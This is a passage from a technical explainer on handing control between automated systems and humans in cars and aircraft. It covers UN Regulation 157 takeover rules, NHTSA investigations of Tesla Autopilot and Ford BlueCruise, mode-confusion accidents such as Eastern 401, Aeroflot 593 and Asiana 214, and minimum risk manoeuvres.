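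A handback can meet the minimum and still be uncomfortable. A driver who takes over at the last moment before the car starts braking has 163 metres left, or 4.5 seconds at full speed, to check the mirrors and perhaps change lanes for the exit. A driver who takes over after 6.1 seconds, the median for drivers who were reading, has about 8.4 seconds left. Since the exit is known minutes in advance, the manufacturer can set the car to request the handback earlier. The experiments suggest that drivers would use some of the extra time to put off taking over, but they would also be under less pressure.

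### Hazards that leave no time for a handback

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. A driver who started braking after 2.06 seconds, the average for drivers given 5 seconds' notice in Gold's study, would have about 76 metres left. Stopping in that distance would require braking at 8.6 m/s², close to the limit of an ordinary car on a dry road. A slower driver, or an average one in the rain, would hit the lorry.

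The system therefore has to avoid the lorry by itself, and the driver takes over afterwards. The regulation classes braking harder than 5 m/s² to avoid a collision as an emergency manoeuvre. The car may delay the handover until the danger has passed, and it may reduce or ignore any driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

The regulation allows for unavoidable collisions. For example, it requires the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing in clear view at speeds up to 60 km/h, but at higher speeds only to try to reduce the risk. Paragraph 5.2.5.4 adds that the system must not deactivate in these harder situations, so a Level 3 system may not respond to an imminent crash by leaving the driver in control.

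### Handback in the 2026 rules

The UN texts on automated driving systems adopted in June 2026 cover far more than motorway lane keeping. The global version is GTR No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it requires manufacturers to show through virtual, track and real-world testing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The final changes to the parallel UN regulation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, amended its requirements for fallback, which is what happens when the system cannot continue.

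These texts rely more on each manufacturer's safety case than on fixed tests, so a manufacturer that relies on a driver as the fallback will need good evidence of how long its own customers take to respond. This could produce better timing than a single figure for every car, but it also makes the outcome depend more on the quality of the manufacturer's experiments.

The regulations also require clear guidance for users on how a system works and where its limits are. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes this requirement in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It points out that showing a vehicle can drive itself does not ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to use it safely.

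China's GB 44721-2026, like Regulation 157, requires a Level 3 system to monitor whether its driver can take over.

### Who is responsible during the handback

Regulation 157 specifies how the car must behave but leaves the driver's legal duties to each country. The difficult period runs from the start of the takeover demand until the driver takes over, while the system is still driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. A transition demand starts a transition period, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The protection lasts until the user takes over or the period runs out, whichever comes first. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. The government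 planned to bring the whole system into operation in 2027.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed the driver of a highly automated car to turn away from the traffic, but the driver must remain alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request. The same duty applies even without a request if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The system has to give the driver enough time to take over, but the Act does not specify how many seconds that is.

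Suppose a car gives its driver 10 seconds to take over, but hits another vehicle after 6 seconds, before the driver has done so. In Britain, the driver would still be protected from prosecution for how the car drove. In Germany, a court might have to decide whether an alert driver should have responded sooner. The German rule can take account of how obvious the danger was, but it gives the driver less certainty than the British one.

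Separate rules cover compensation for victims. A British insurer generally has to pay for damage caused by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable largely regardless of fault, whether or not the automation was on.

In March 2021, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed a draft revision of the traffic law that would have required the driver to monitor the car and its surroundings and be ready to take over at any time. After an accident, the authorities would have divided responsibility between the driver and the system's developer. Constant monitoring is hard to reconcile with Level 3 automation, because the driver is supposed to be able to look away.

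### Level 2 systems can release control without notice

UNECE states in UN Regulation 171 that at Level 2 there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility", so Level 2 systems have no equivalent of the 10-second demand. A system that detects it is outside its operating limits can become inactive, meaning it stays switched on but does not steer, brake or accelerate. For example, steering support can stop at once if the lane markings disappear.

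Immediate handback is safe only if the driver is already supervising. Monitoring of hands or eyes under Regulation 171 therefore has to check that a Level 2 driver is ready to take over at once, whereas monitoring at Level 3 checks whether the driver could take over in several seconds. At Level 2, a monitoring system that accepts a driver who looks at the road only occasionally is dangerous.

### Tesla's Autopilot at emergency scenes

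NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, EA22-002, began with crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in a second, so a driver who had not already noticed the hazard could do almost nothing.

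Forward collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. In the crashes with available video, drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars' data. Nine received no visual or audible alert about their attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine received none after they last switched Autopilot on. Tesla's monitoring checked for hands on the wheel, and these drivers mostly satisfied it without reacting to what was ahead.

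NHTSA expanded the investigation beyond crashes with emergency vehicles. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

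| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. NHTSA concluded that the warnings had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged. It compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with permissive operating limits.

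### Why late release need not have caused the crashes

The times in NHTSA's data suggest that something went wrong in these crashes before Autopilot gave up control, so the one-second figure doesn't show that a late handback caused them. At 70 mph, a scene that is visible for 8 seconds comes into view 250 metres away. A supervising driver who took 2 seconds to react could stop in the remaining distance by braking fairly gently, at about 2.6 m/s². That driver would not have needed Autopilot to disengage first, because a Level 2 driver can override the system at any time.

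The approaching collision may also have caused the release. Emergency braking or a driver's sudden movement of the wheel can turn off the automation at the last moment, although NHTSA did not say what triggered the release in these cases. If either did, the short interval shows when the driver or the car reacted, but not that the driver had been waiting for control. A release in the last second also does not keep a crash out of NHTSA's records, because the reporting rules cover systems that were on shortly before the impact.

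A warning 5 seconds before impact could still have helped. A distracted driver who started braking 2.06 seconds later, the average for Gold's drivers, could have stopped the car in time by braking at about 5.3 m/s². But Autopilot would have had to detect the danger by then. Disengaging 5 seconds earlier without a clear alert might have left an inattentive driver in a car that nobody was steering.

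The data cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who noticed an emergency vehicle and steered around it. They therefore cannot show how often people using Autopilot fail to respond, but they do show that in many of the crashes the driver had enough time to respond and did not use it.

Disengagement played a more direct part in another group of 55 crashes, in which the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the driver overrode the steering. These drivers had control of the steering but apparently did not know it. Regulation 157 prohibits this kind of partial disengagement at Level 3.

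### The recall and its review

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of every model equipped with any version of Autopilot, about 2.03 million cars in the United States. Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse, and promised a software update intended to keep drivers engaged and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99%, had received the remedy by the January 2026 report.

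When NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024, it opened a review of whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the recall update, as well as concerns from the agency's own tests. Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

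According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), in one test the agency obscured the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. That test is stronger evidence than the 20 crashes because it compared the warnings directly. The crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, since even a good one would not prevent every crash, and their number means little without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

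### BlueCruise and the driver's short glances

In the fatal Ford crashes of 2024, the system did not release control. The NTSB investigated the San Antonio crash and another in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024. In Philadelphia, a Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stationary car and pushed it into another. Neither the Ford driver nor the car braked, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. The NTSB found that the Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone.

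BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes, whereas some systems measure only hands on the wheel. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds straight, the car gives an alert. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, the first alert is only visual, and a sound follows 3 seconds later if they don't look up. At 75 mph, the car travels about 268 metres in the 8 seconds before the sound. If the driver keeps ignoring the alerts, the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops.

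The 5-second alert timer restarted whenever the system detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds, so a driver could in principle look at the road less than 4% of the time and never receive an alert. In San Antonio, the driver's glances at the central screen each lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds, well under the limit, but together they took up most of the last 5 seconds. The system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

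The Philadelphia crash also showed that the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require Level 2 cars to add up short distractions over a longer period and to recognise when an object such as a phone is holding the driver's attention. It made a similar recommendation to Ford for its new vehicles and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can handle.

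NHTSA's investigation focuses on how the cars respond to stationary vehicles. Its *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) announced an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 cars. NHTSA gives 62 mph as the speed at which the cruise control stops responding to stationary objects, slightly below the NTSB's figure of 65. The agency had found 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving BlueCruise and related Ford systems. In many of the reports about stopped or slow vehicles, drivers said they had expected the car to slow down and had to brake hard when it did not.

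Those drivers avoided a crash because they were watching, but their surprise shows they did not know where the system's limit was. NHTSA said it would also assess how well drivers can respond when a situation exceeds what the system can do. In June 2025, it asked Ford for more information about four frontal collisions, two of them fatal (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025).

An alert at 62 mph could have told drivers that the cruise control would no longer stop for a stationary car, without the sensors first having to detect one. The warning would have been useful, but people who regularly drive faster would have received it on almost every motorway trip, and many would probably have learned to ignore it. A lower maximum speed for hands-free driving would not depend on drivers' attention.

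### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew Level 3

Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Both companies withdrew their systems in 2026. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it introduced in January because of weak demand and high production costs, according to press reports. BMW dropped its system from the revised 7 Series, also reportedly for commercial reasons.

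Other explanations are interpretations, but the products' limits make some plausible. BMW's system worked only up to 60 km/h, so drivers on a motorway could use it mostly in traffic jams. Mercedes' system eventually worked up to 95 km/h in Germany, but only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. BMW already offered a hands-free Level 2 system that worked up to 130 km/h. Many customers may have preferred a system they had to supervise but could use for most of a journey.

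The handback also makes Level 3 more expensive, because a car that must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after most failures needs backup sensors, computers, steering and brakes. A Level 2 manufacturer can rely much more on the driver. Level 3 may also shift responsibility for the car's driving towards the manufacturer. Both would encourage a company to improve its Level 2 system first, but neither company was reported to have named liability as the deciding factor.

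The reported reasons for the withdrawals did not include a safety problem, so the withdrawals are not evidence that drivers were failing to take over safely. With fewer Level 3 cars on the road, there will be less evidence of how well ordinary owners respond to a transition demand after months of use.

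## Showing who is in control

A person can gain control of a vehicle without noticing. Some Tesla drivers in NHTSA's investigation had accidentally switched off Autosteer and apparently did not realise it. Pilots can likewise believe that the autopilot is still holding the altitude when it is not.

These are cases of mode confusion. An autopilot normally has one mode for pitch and another for roll, and the autothrust has its own, so a crew has to keep track of three modes at once. There are several ways to lose track:

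- The mode changes without a command. For example, an autopilot climbing to a selected altitude switches by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off.
- Only part of the system disengages. The rest keeps working, so the vehicle still seems to be under automatic control.
- One control has different effects in different modes. Braking switches off cruise control in many cars, but in a Level 3 car it may only start a transition demand.
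- The display shows the right mode, but the person doesn't look at it or doesn't understand what it implies.

### Eastern 401: altitude hold released unnoticed

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people on board broke off its approach to Miami because the light showing that the nose wheel was locked down had not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and began working on the light.

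The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) explains that a pilot could accidentally release the altitude hold by pushing or pulling the control column with 15 to 20 pounds of force. The autopilot then held the aircraft's pitch angle instead of its altitude, but it stayed engaged and its lever did not move. No warning sounded, but a light on the panel below the windscreen went out and "ALT" disappeared from each pilot's display.

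At a constant pitch angle, an aircraft that loses thrust starts to descend. The flight recorder shows what happened:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 288 s | A slight downward movement begins, and the aircraft loses 100 feet; altitude hold has probably released |
| About 258 s | A nose-up input stops the loss as the aircraft turns to a new heading |
| 160 s | The first of several reductions in engine power |
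| 94 s | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet from its selected altitude; nobody comments |
| 32 s | A controller who has seen 900 feet on the radar display asks how things are going |
| 7 s | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |

The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later of their injuries.

The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the column while turning to speak to the second officer, but did not establish this. It also found that the aircraft's two pitch computers released altitude hold at different forces, 15 pounds for the first and 20 for the second. If the crew was using the first computer, a push between those forces would have removed "ALT" from the captain's display but left it on the first officer's. The NTSB did not consider this mismatch critical because it believed the crew was using the second computer, in which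 case both displays would have been correct.

The autopilot kept following the selected heading until the crash. It may have seemed to the crew to be working normally, because it turned the aircraft when they commanded it to. They also had little experience with the mode it had entered. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, Eastern's policy limited use of that mode.

A clearer mode display might not have saved the flight, since the altimeters showed the descent and nobody was watching them either. The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's preoccupation with the nose wheel light. A persistent alert would have had a better chance than a half-second chime. The aircraft did have a flashing amber light for altitude deviations, but on Eastern's L-1011s it did not work below 2,500 feet above the ground, which the NTSB recommended changing.

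### Aeroflot 593: only the roll control disengaged

On the night of 22 March 1994, an Aeroflot Airbus A310 was flying over Siberia at 10,100 metres with 75 people on board. A captain had let his 15-year-old son sit in the left-hand pilot's seat and turn the control wheel while the autopilot was engaged. The captain, standing behind the seat, used the autopilot's heading controls to turn the aircraft left and then back towards its course.

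The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) concluded that the boy and the co-pilot were holding their control wheels. When the autopilot tried to reduce the bank, they resisted it without meaning to. At a combined force of 11 to 13 kilograms, a safety mechanism uncoupled the autopilot's actuator from the ailerons, as it would for a pilot deliberately overpowering the autopilot. The A310's manual gave a higher figure, 15 to 17 kilograms.

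The autopilot no longer controlled roll, but it stayed engaged and kept holding altitude. No light or sound warned the crew of this partial release, and the displays still showed the mode the captain had selected. An experienced pilot holding the controls alone would have felt the release. But the co-pilot and the boy were both applying force, so the co-pilot could have thought the boy was causing the change.

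The aircraft began rolling right, at first too slowly for anyone to feel. The boy noticed before the pilots did and asked why it was turning. The pilots suggested it was entering a holding pattern, possibly because the navigation display had drawn a false course line. By then the bank was past 20 degrees and increasing at 2 to 2.5 degrees per second.

The part of the autopilot that was still working made things worse. To hold altitude in a turn, the wings have to produce more lift than the aircraft's weight:

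lift ÷ weight = 1 ÷ cos(bank angle)

To hold altitude in a turn, the wings must produce lift equal to 1.04 times the aircraft's weight at 15 degrees of bank, 1.41 times at 45 degrees and 1.56 times at 50 degrees. The autopilot therefore kept increasing the angle of attack as the bank grew. Soon after the bank passed 50 degrees, when the recorder showed a load of 1.6 g, the wings began to buffet, a sign of an approaching stall. The co-pilot started to correct the roll two seconds later, at 63 degrees, but the aircraft stalled and eventually entered a spin, and everyone on board died.

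If the whole autopilot had disengaged at the start, the usual warning would have sounded while the bank was still about 15 degrees. But only the roll control released at first, and the warning came some 42 seconds later, when the bank was between 80 and 90 degrees. The investigators put the captain's decision to let his son fly first among the causes, but they also listed the lack of a signal that the roll control had released. Russia's airworthiness standard already called for a noticeable signal wherever pilots could switch off an automatic system without meaning to.

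### Asiana 214: autothrust that would not restore speed

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 carrying 307 people, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. It was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, he selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the autopilot panel. The altitude set was higher than the aircraft's, so the aircraft began to climb.

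The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. Neither he, the instructor beside him, nor the observer behind them noticed the change.

At 500 feet the aircraft was at its correct approach speed of 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and the speed was falling. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not start to abandon the landing until below 100 feet. The instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots. The aircraft could no longer climb away in time, and it hit the seawall in front of the runway, killing three passengers.

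The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that Asiana's crews informally switched both off and then turned the instructor's back on, but on this flight the two were never off at the same time. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the practice. A pilot had little reason to expect that a switch for steering cues would determine whether the autothrottle controlled speed.

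Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. NTSB member Robert Sumwalt rejected an Asiana instructor's description of the behaviour as an "anomaly", because Boeing had designed the autothrottle to work that way. But FlightGlobal reported that he also said an FAA test pilot flying the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, had not understood the feature either.

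The test pilot's confusion is good evidence that the crew's mistake was more than carelessness. The NTSB listed the complexity of the automatic systems, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of them, as contributing factors. But it included the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed in the probable cause, since the falling speed was displayed throughout. The autothrottle left the levers where the pilot had put them, unlike the one on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, but the result was much the same.

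### What pilots know and where they look

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion among airline pilots in the years before the Aeroflot crash. They collected their work on the flight management system, the computer that pilots program with a route and a vertical profile, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). One paper in the collection takes its title from a pilot's question, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Another describes an experiment in which 20 pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator through tasks that tested their knowledge of the system. Most of their difficulties arose because they lost track of the active mode or didn't fully understand how the modes worked.

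Those results don't show whether pilots fail to look at the mode display or look at it without understanding. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described an experiment designed to find out. Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois had 10 captains and 10 first officers, all Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, fly a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator while a camera tracked their eyes. Air traffic instructions repeatedly forced them to change modes. The researchers also made the mode display show false information three times, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots noticed.

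Sarter and her colleagues reported in 2007 that the pilots they studied looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode displays. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected had actually engaged, and often missed automatic mode changes. In other cases they looked at the display but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft.

Cockpit layout is part of the problem. Pilots select a mode on one panel and have to confirm it on another display. Mumaw listed this separation as a concern, along with mode changes that happen without pilot input.

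The false displays were a demanding test because the aircraft was flying normally. A pilot who trusted the altimeter over the mode display was not necessarily careless. In an accident like Asiana 214, however, the mode display is useful because it can show the problem before the speed changes.

Eye tracking is also a limited measure of what people know. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication does not ensure that a person is aware of it or understands it. A person may also be aware of something without looking directly at it. Experimenters who track pilots' eyes therefore also have to ask them what they believed or watch what they did.

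### Searching for confusing modes by computer

Experiments can test only a few situations and may miss a confusing sequence that nobody thought to include. In 2002, the computer scientist John Rushby published a way to search for such sequences systematically using model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach.

The engineer writes one description of how the autopilot actually changes modes and another of how a pilot thinks it does. The program runs the same events through both and searches for any sequence after which they give different predictions of what the aircraft will do.

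Rushby tested the method on a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Suppose that a pilot is climbing in vertical speed mode, in which a wheel on the panel sets the rate of climb, and wants to level off at 5,000 feet:

| Event | What the pilot expects | What the autopilot is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects 5,000 feet | Aircraft will level off at 5,000 feet | Vertical speed mode, with altitude capture armed |
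| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | The same | Altitude capture active, nothing armed |
| Pilot turns the wheel to climb more gently | Aircraft will level off, but later | Vertical speed mode, nothing armed |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | It levels off | It keeps climbing |

An armed mode is one that is waiting to become active. If the pilot turns the wheel while altitude capture is armed, the aircraft still levels off. If the pilot turns it a few seconds later, once capture has become active, the autopilot drops the altitude target. Capture changes from armed to active without a command.

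An engineer could find this problem by hand because the example has so few states. But a system with 20 on-off conditions has more than a million combinations, and a program can check them all. If the program finds a disagreement, the manufacturer can change the autopilot or correct the training, then run the check again.

The method depends on how well the second description matches what pilots think. Rushby suggested basing it on training material or expert advice, but pilots may have learned something different in service. The program also cannot determine how often a sequence will occur or whether a pilot will look at the display in time. For Asiana 214, a check against the simple belief that an engaged autothrottle always controls speed would have found HOLD as a counterexample, but only if someone had first thought to write that belief down.

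### Rules for mode displays in aircraft

Paragraph (i) of the US airliner rule in the eCFR requires manufacturers to design the flight guidance system to minimise crew errors and confusion about its behaviour. The system must show the current mode, any armed modes, and all transitions and reversions (fallbacks to another mode, such as the change from altitude hold to pitch hold on Eastern 401). Both pilots must be able to see these indications in any expected lighting.

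The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows what the pilot selected, which may differ from what the system is doing. On Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, the autopilot lever stayed in place after the altitude hold released.

Under paragraph 44 of the FAA circular, the display should show as simply as possible what the system is doing, what it will do next and what its targets are. Active and armed modes should appear in different places and in different colours. When an armed mode becomes active, the display should briefly draw attention to it, for example by flashing it or putting a box around it for ten seconds. The circular recommends that manufacturers display the altitude capture mode, because a pilot's actions may have different effects while it is active, as in Rushby's example.

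A box that marks a mode change for ten seconds helps only if it attracts the pilot's attention or the pilot happens to look during that time. If a pilot checks the mode display every 30 seconds and the box does not attract attention, the pilot will see it only about a third of the time. A box that stayed until a pilot acknowledged the change would be harder to miss, but crews would have to acknowledge many routine changes on every flight.

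The FAA says that mode displays alone may not be enough, especially when the crew is busy. In service, they have sometimes been unclear or "not compelling enough". The FAA therefore advises manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed a mode change and to add an alert if necessary, but to reserve sounds for special cases.

This guidance would have applied differently to each of the three accidents. The crew of Aeroflot 593 needed an accurate indication, because their display showed a roll mode that the autopilot could no longer carry out. On Eastern 401, the indication was probably correct but easy to miss, because it consisted of letters disappearing. In the third accident, the display in front of the crew correctly showed HOLD, so only an alert tied to the consequences of that mode, such as one for low speed with the autothrottle in HOLD, would have done more.

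According to paragraph 43 of the circular, pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs, and have set the wrong target on controls that combine two knobs on one shaft. Some who moved to a new type of aircraft have confused the take-off/go-around button with the autothrust disengage button, because the two types placed them differently. The FAA recommends distinctive shapes and positions for controls, and similar designs across aircraft types.

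### Drivers who misjudge the system

Drivers can be wrong about whether a system is on, or know that it is on but misunderstand what it requires of them. Recent research has concentrated on how well drivers supervise, which is relevant to both mistakes. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which a Level 2 system failed on every automated drive, with no sign of trouble on any display. The car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle, as though its sensors had missed it. The researchers told participants to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and varied the position of the dangerous motorcycle so that participants could not learn where to look.

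A missed motorcycle is a good test of supervision, because the system cannot show the driver that it has failed to detect something. Its mode display would still correctly show that the system was on. However, drivers who encounter a failure on every trip probably watch more closely than owners whose cars have worked well for months.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers in a simulator concentrated more on their surroundings when driving manually, and that their attention shifted when the automation was on. If drivers adjust their attention to the mode they believe is active, a driver who mistakes the mode will also watch the wrong things.

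Surveys give a better idea of how many drivers misunderstand what they must do while using a system. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked regular users of three Level 2 systems, all of which require constant supervision, whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour on the road, and people who choose different cars may differ in other ways. But the large gap between the systems suggests that design or marketing influences what drivers believe.

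### A state table for a car with Levels 2 and 3

A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 creates a new opportunity for confusion, because it steers itself in either mode but watches the road for the driver in only one:

| State | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver | Driver |
| Cruise control only | Driver steers, car controls speed | Driver |
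| Level 2 | Car | Driver |
| Level 3 | Car | Car |
| Transition demand | Car | Car, while the driver prepares to take over |

The next table lists the main changes between these states. The Level 3 cues follow UN Regulation 157, and the others describe a plausible design:

| Change | Cue | Could it pass unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to Level 2 | Driver presses a button and a steering symbol lights up | Yes, if the system does not start and the driver assumes that it has |
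| Level 2 to cruise control only | Steering symbol goes out, perhaps with a sound | Yes, because the car keeps its speed and may stay in its lane for a second or two |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | Driver uses a separate control; an "A" or "AUTO" symbol and a light near the driver's line of sight come on | Unlikely, but the driver could miss a message that the car has refused |
| Level 3 to transition demand | Light flashes or changes colour, with a sound, a vibration or both | Unlikely if the driver is awake |
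| Transition demand to manual | Symbol or takeover instruction goes out | Possibly, if the driver expects the car to go on helping |
| Level 3 to Level 2, automatically | None, because the regulation prohibits it | Very likely if it were allowed |

The change in the last row is the most dangerous. If the car stopped steering, the driver would soon feel it drift. If it changed from Level 3 to Level 2, it would keep the same lane and speed, and only the duty to watch the road would pass to the driver. A driver absorbed in a film would have no reason to look up. Even if the Level 2 system warned drivers after they had looked away for 5 seconds, as BlueCruise does, a car at 130 km/h would travel 180 metres before the warning, with nobody watching the road.

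Paragraph 6.2.6 of the United Nations regulation bars automatic changes to a lower level of automation. The drawback is that the driver has to take over all of the driving at once, except that steering support may fade out gradually. More help might make the first few seconds easier.

A driver may still switch on Level 2 deliberately after taking over. If the Level 2 system allows hands-free driving, the driver can't tell which mode is active by whether their hands are on the wheel, so the two modes need clearly different displays. The regulation helps by requiring a dedicated control for Level 3. If one button switched on the highest level available, a driver used to getting Level 3 might press it on a road unsuitable for Level 3, get Level 2, and start reading.

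The driver also needs to know when the car has refused to enter Level 3. The regulation requires at least a visual message, but not a sound, so a driver who presses the control and immediately picks up a phone could miss it. A car in manual mode would soon begin to drift, but if Level 2 was already on, the car would keep steering just as the driver expected.

When a Level 3 system switches off, the cue is partly that a signal disappears, as it was on Eastern 401. The regulation normally requires a sound as well, but not if the driver has taken over after a transition demand that already included one. This exception is reasonable for a driver who took over deliberately, but a driver who grabbed the wheel in surprise might not know whether the car was still steering. A short confirming tone would make this clear.

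## What the system does when nobody takes over

A driver may not respond to a transition demand because they are asleep, suddenly ill or out of the seat. A Level 4 robotaxi may have nobody on board. The system often can't determine why nobody is responding, so it needs a fallback that works without a person.

A car's fallback is usually to stop, but an aeroplane can stop safely only after landing, and the nearest suitable runway may be half an hour away. An ordinary autopilot holds the flight path but doesn't select a runway. On 14 August 2005, the cabin of Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737, failed to pressurise after take-off from Cyprus, and lack of oxygen disabled the pilots. The autopilot followed the programmed route to Athens and circled nearby until an engine ran out of fuel. The aircraft then crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

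### The minimum risk manoeuvre in a Level 3 car

Paragraph 5.5 of UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, sets out the minimum risk manoeuvre that follows an unanswered transition demand or a severe failure. The car must come to a standstill unless the driver switches the system off during the manoeuvre.

The car has to stop wherever the risk is lowest, given the traffic, the weather and any failure. The options include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. If the best place is in another lane, a car that can change lanes during the manoeuvre must do so. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. If it can't detect the lane markings, it follows a path that suits the road and the surrounding traffic.

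The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which gives drivers behind time to react. It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or for longer after a severe failure. The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts. During a lane change the car replaces them with the indicator, because flashing both sides would hide which way it is going.

A lane change should not normally start in the first 3 seconds. The regulation makes exceptions for a failure, for a hard shoulder that is about to end and for a lane change no riskier than an ordinary one. A car that braked from 130 km/h at the full 4 m/s² for those 3 seconds would slow to 87 km/h and might then have to join traffic moving 43 km/h faster. At 1 m/s² it would still be doing 119 km/h. The regulation calls for the system to reduce speed before the lane change where appropriate, for example to match the traffic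 in the other lane, so it will often be better for a car that is going to change lanes to brake gently at first.

The regulation also lets the car disturb other traffic more than usual:

| | Ordinary lane change | During a minimum risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking the car should impose on an approaching vehicle | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| Smallest gap to an approaching vehicle | 1.0 s | 0.5 s towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, otherwise 1.0 s |
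| Smallest gap to a vehicle behind that is no faster | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |

At 90 km/h, a half-second gap is 12.5 metres. Drivers would find that uncomfortably close, but it may be safer than leaving a stationary car in a traffic lane.

Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't move away without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. The restart requirement prevents a driver who slept through the demand from pressing a button and going back to sleep. But restarting the car takes only seconds, so the requirement does little to stop a determined driver.

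### What counts as a safe stop

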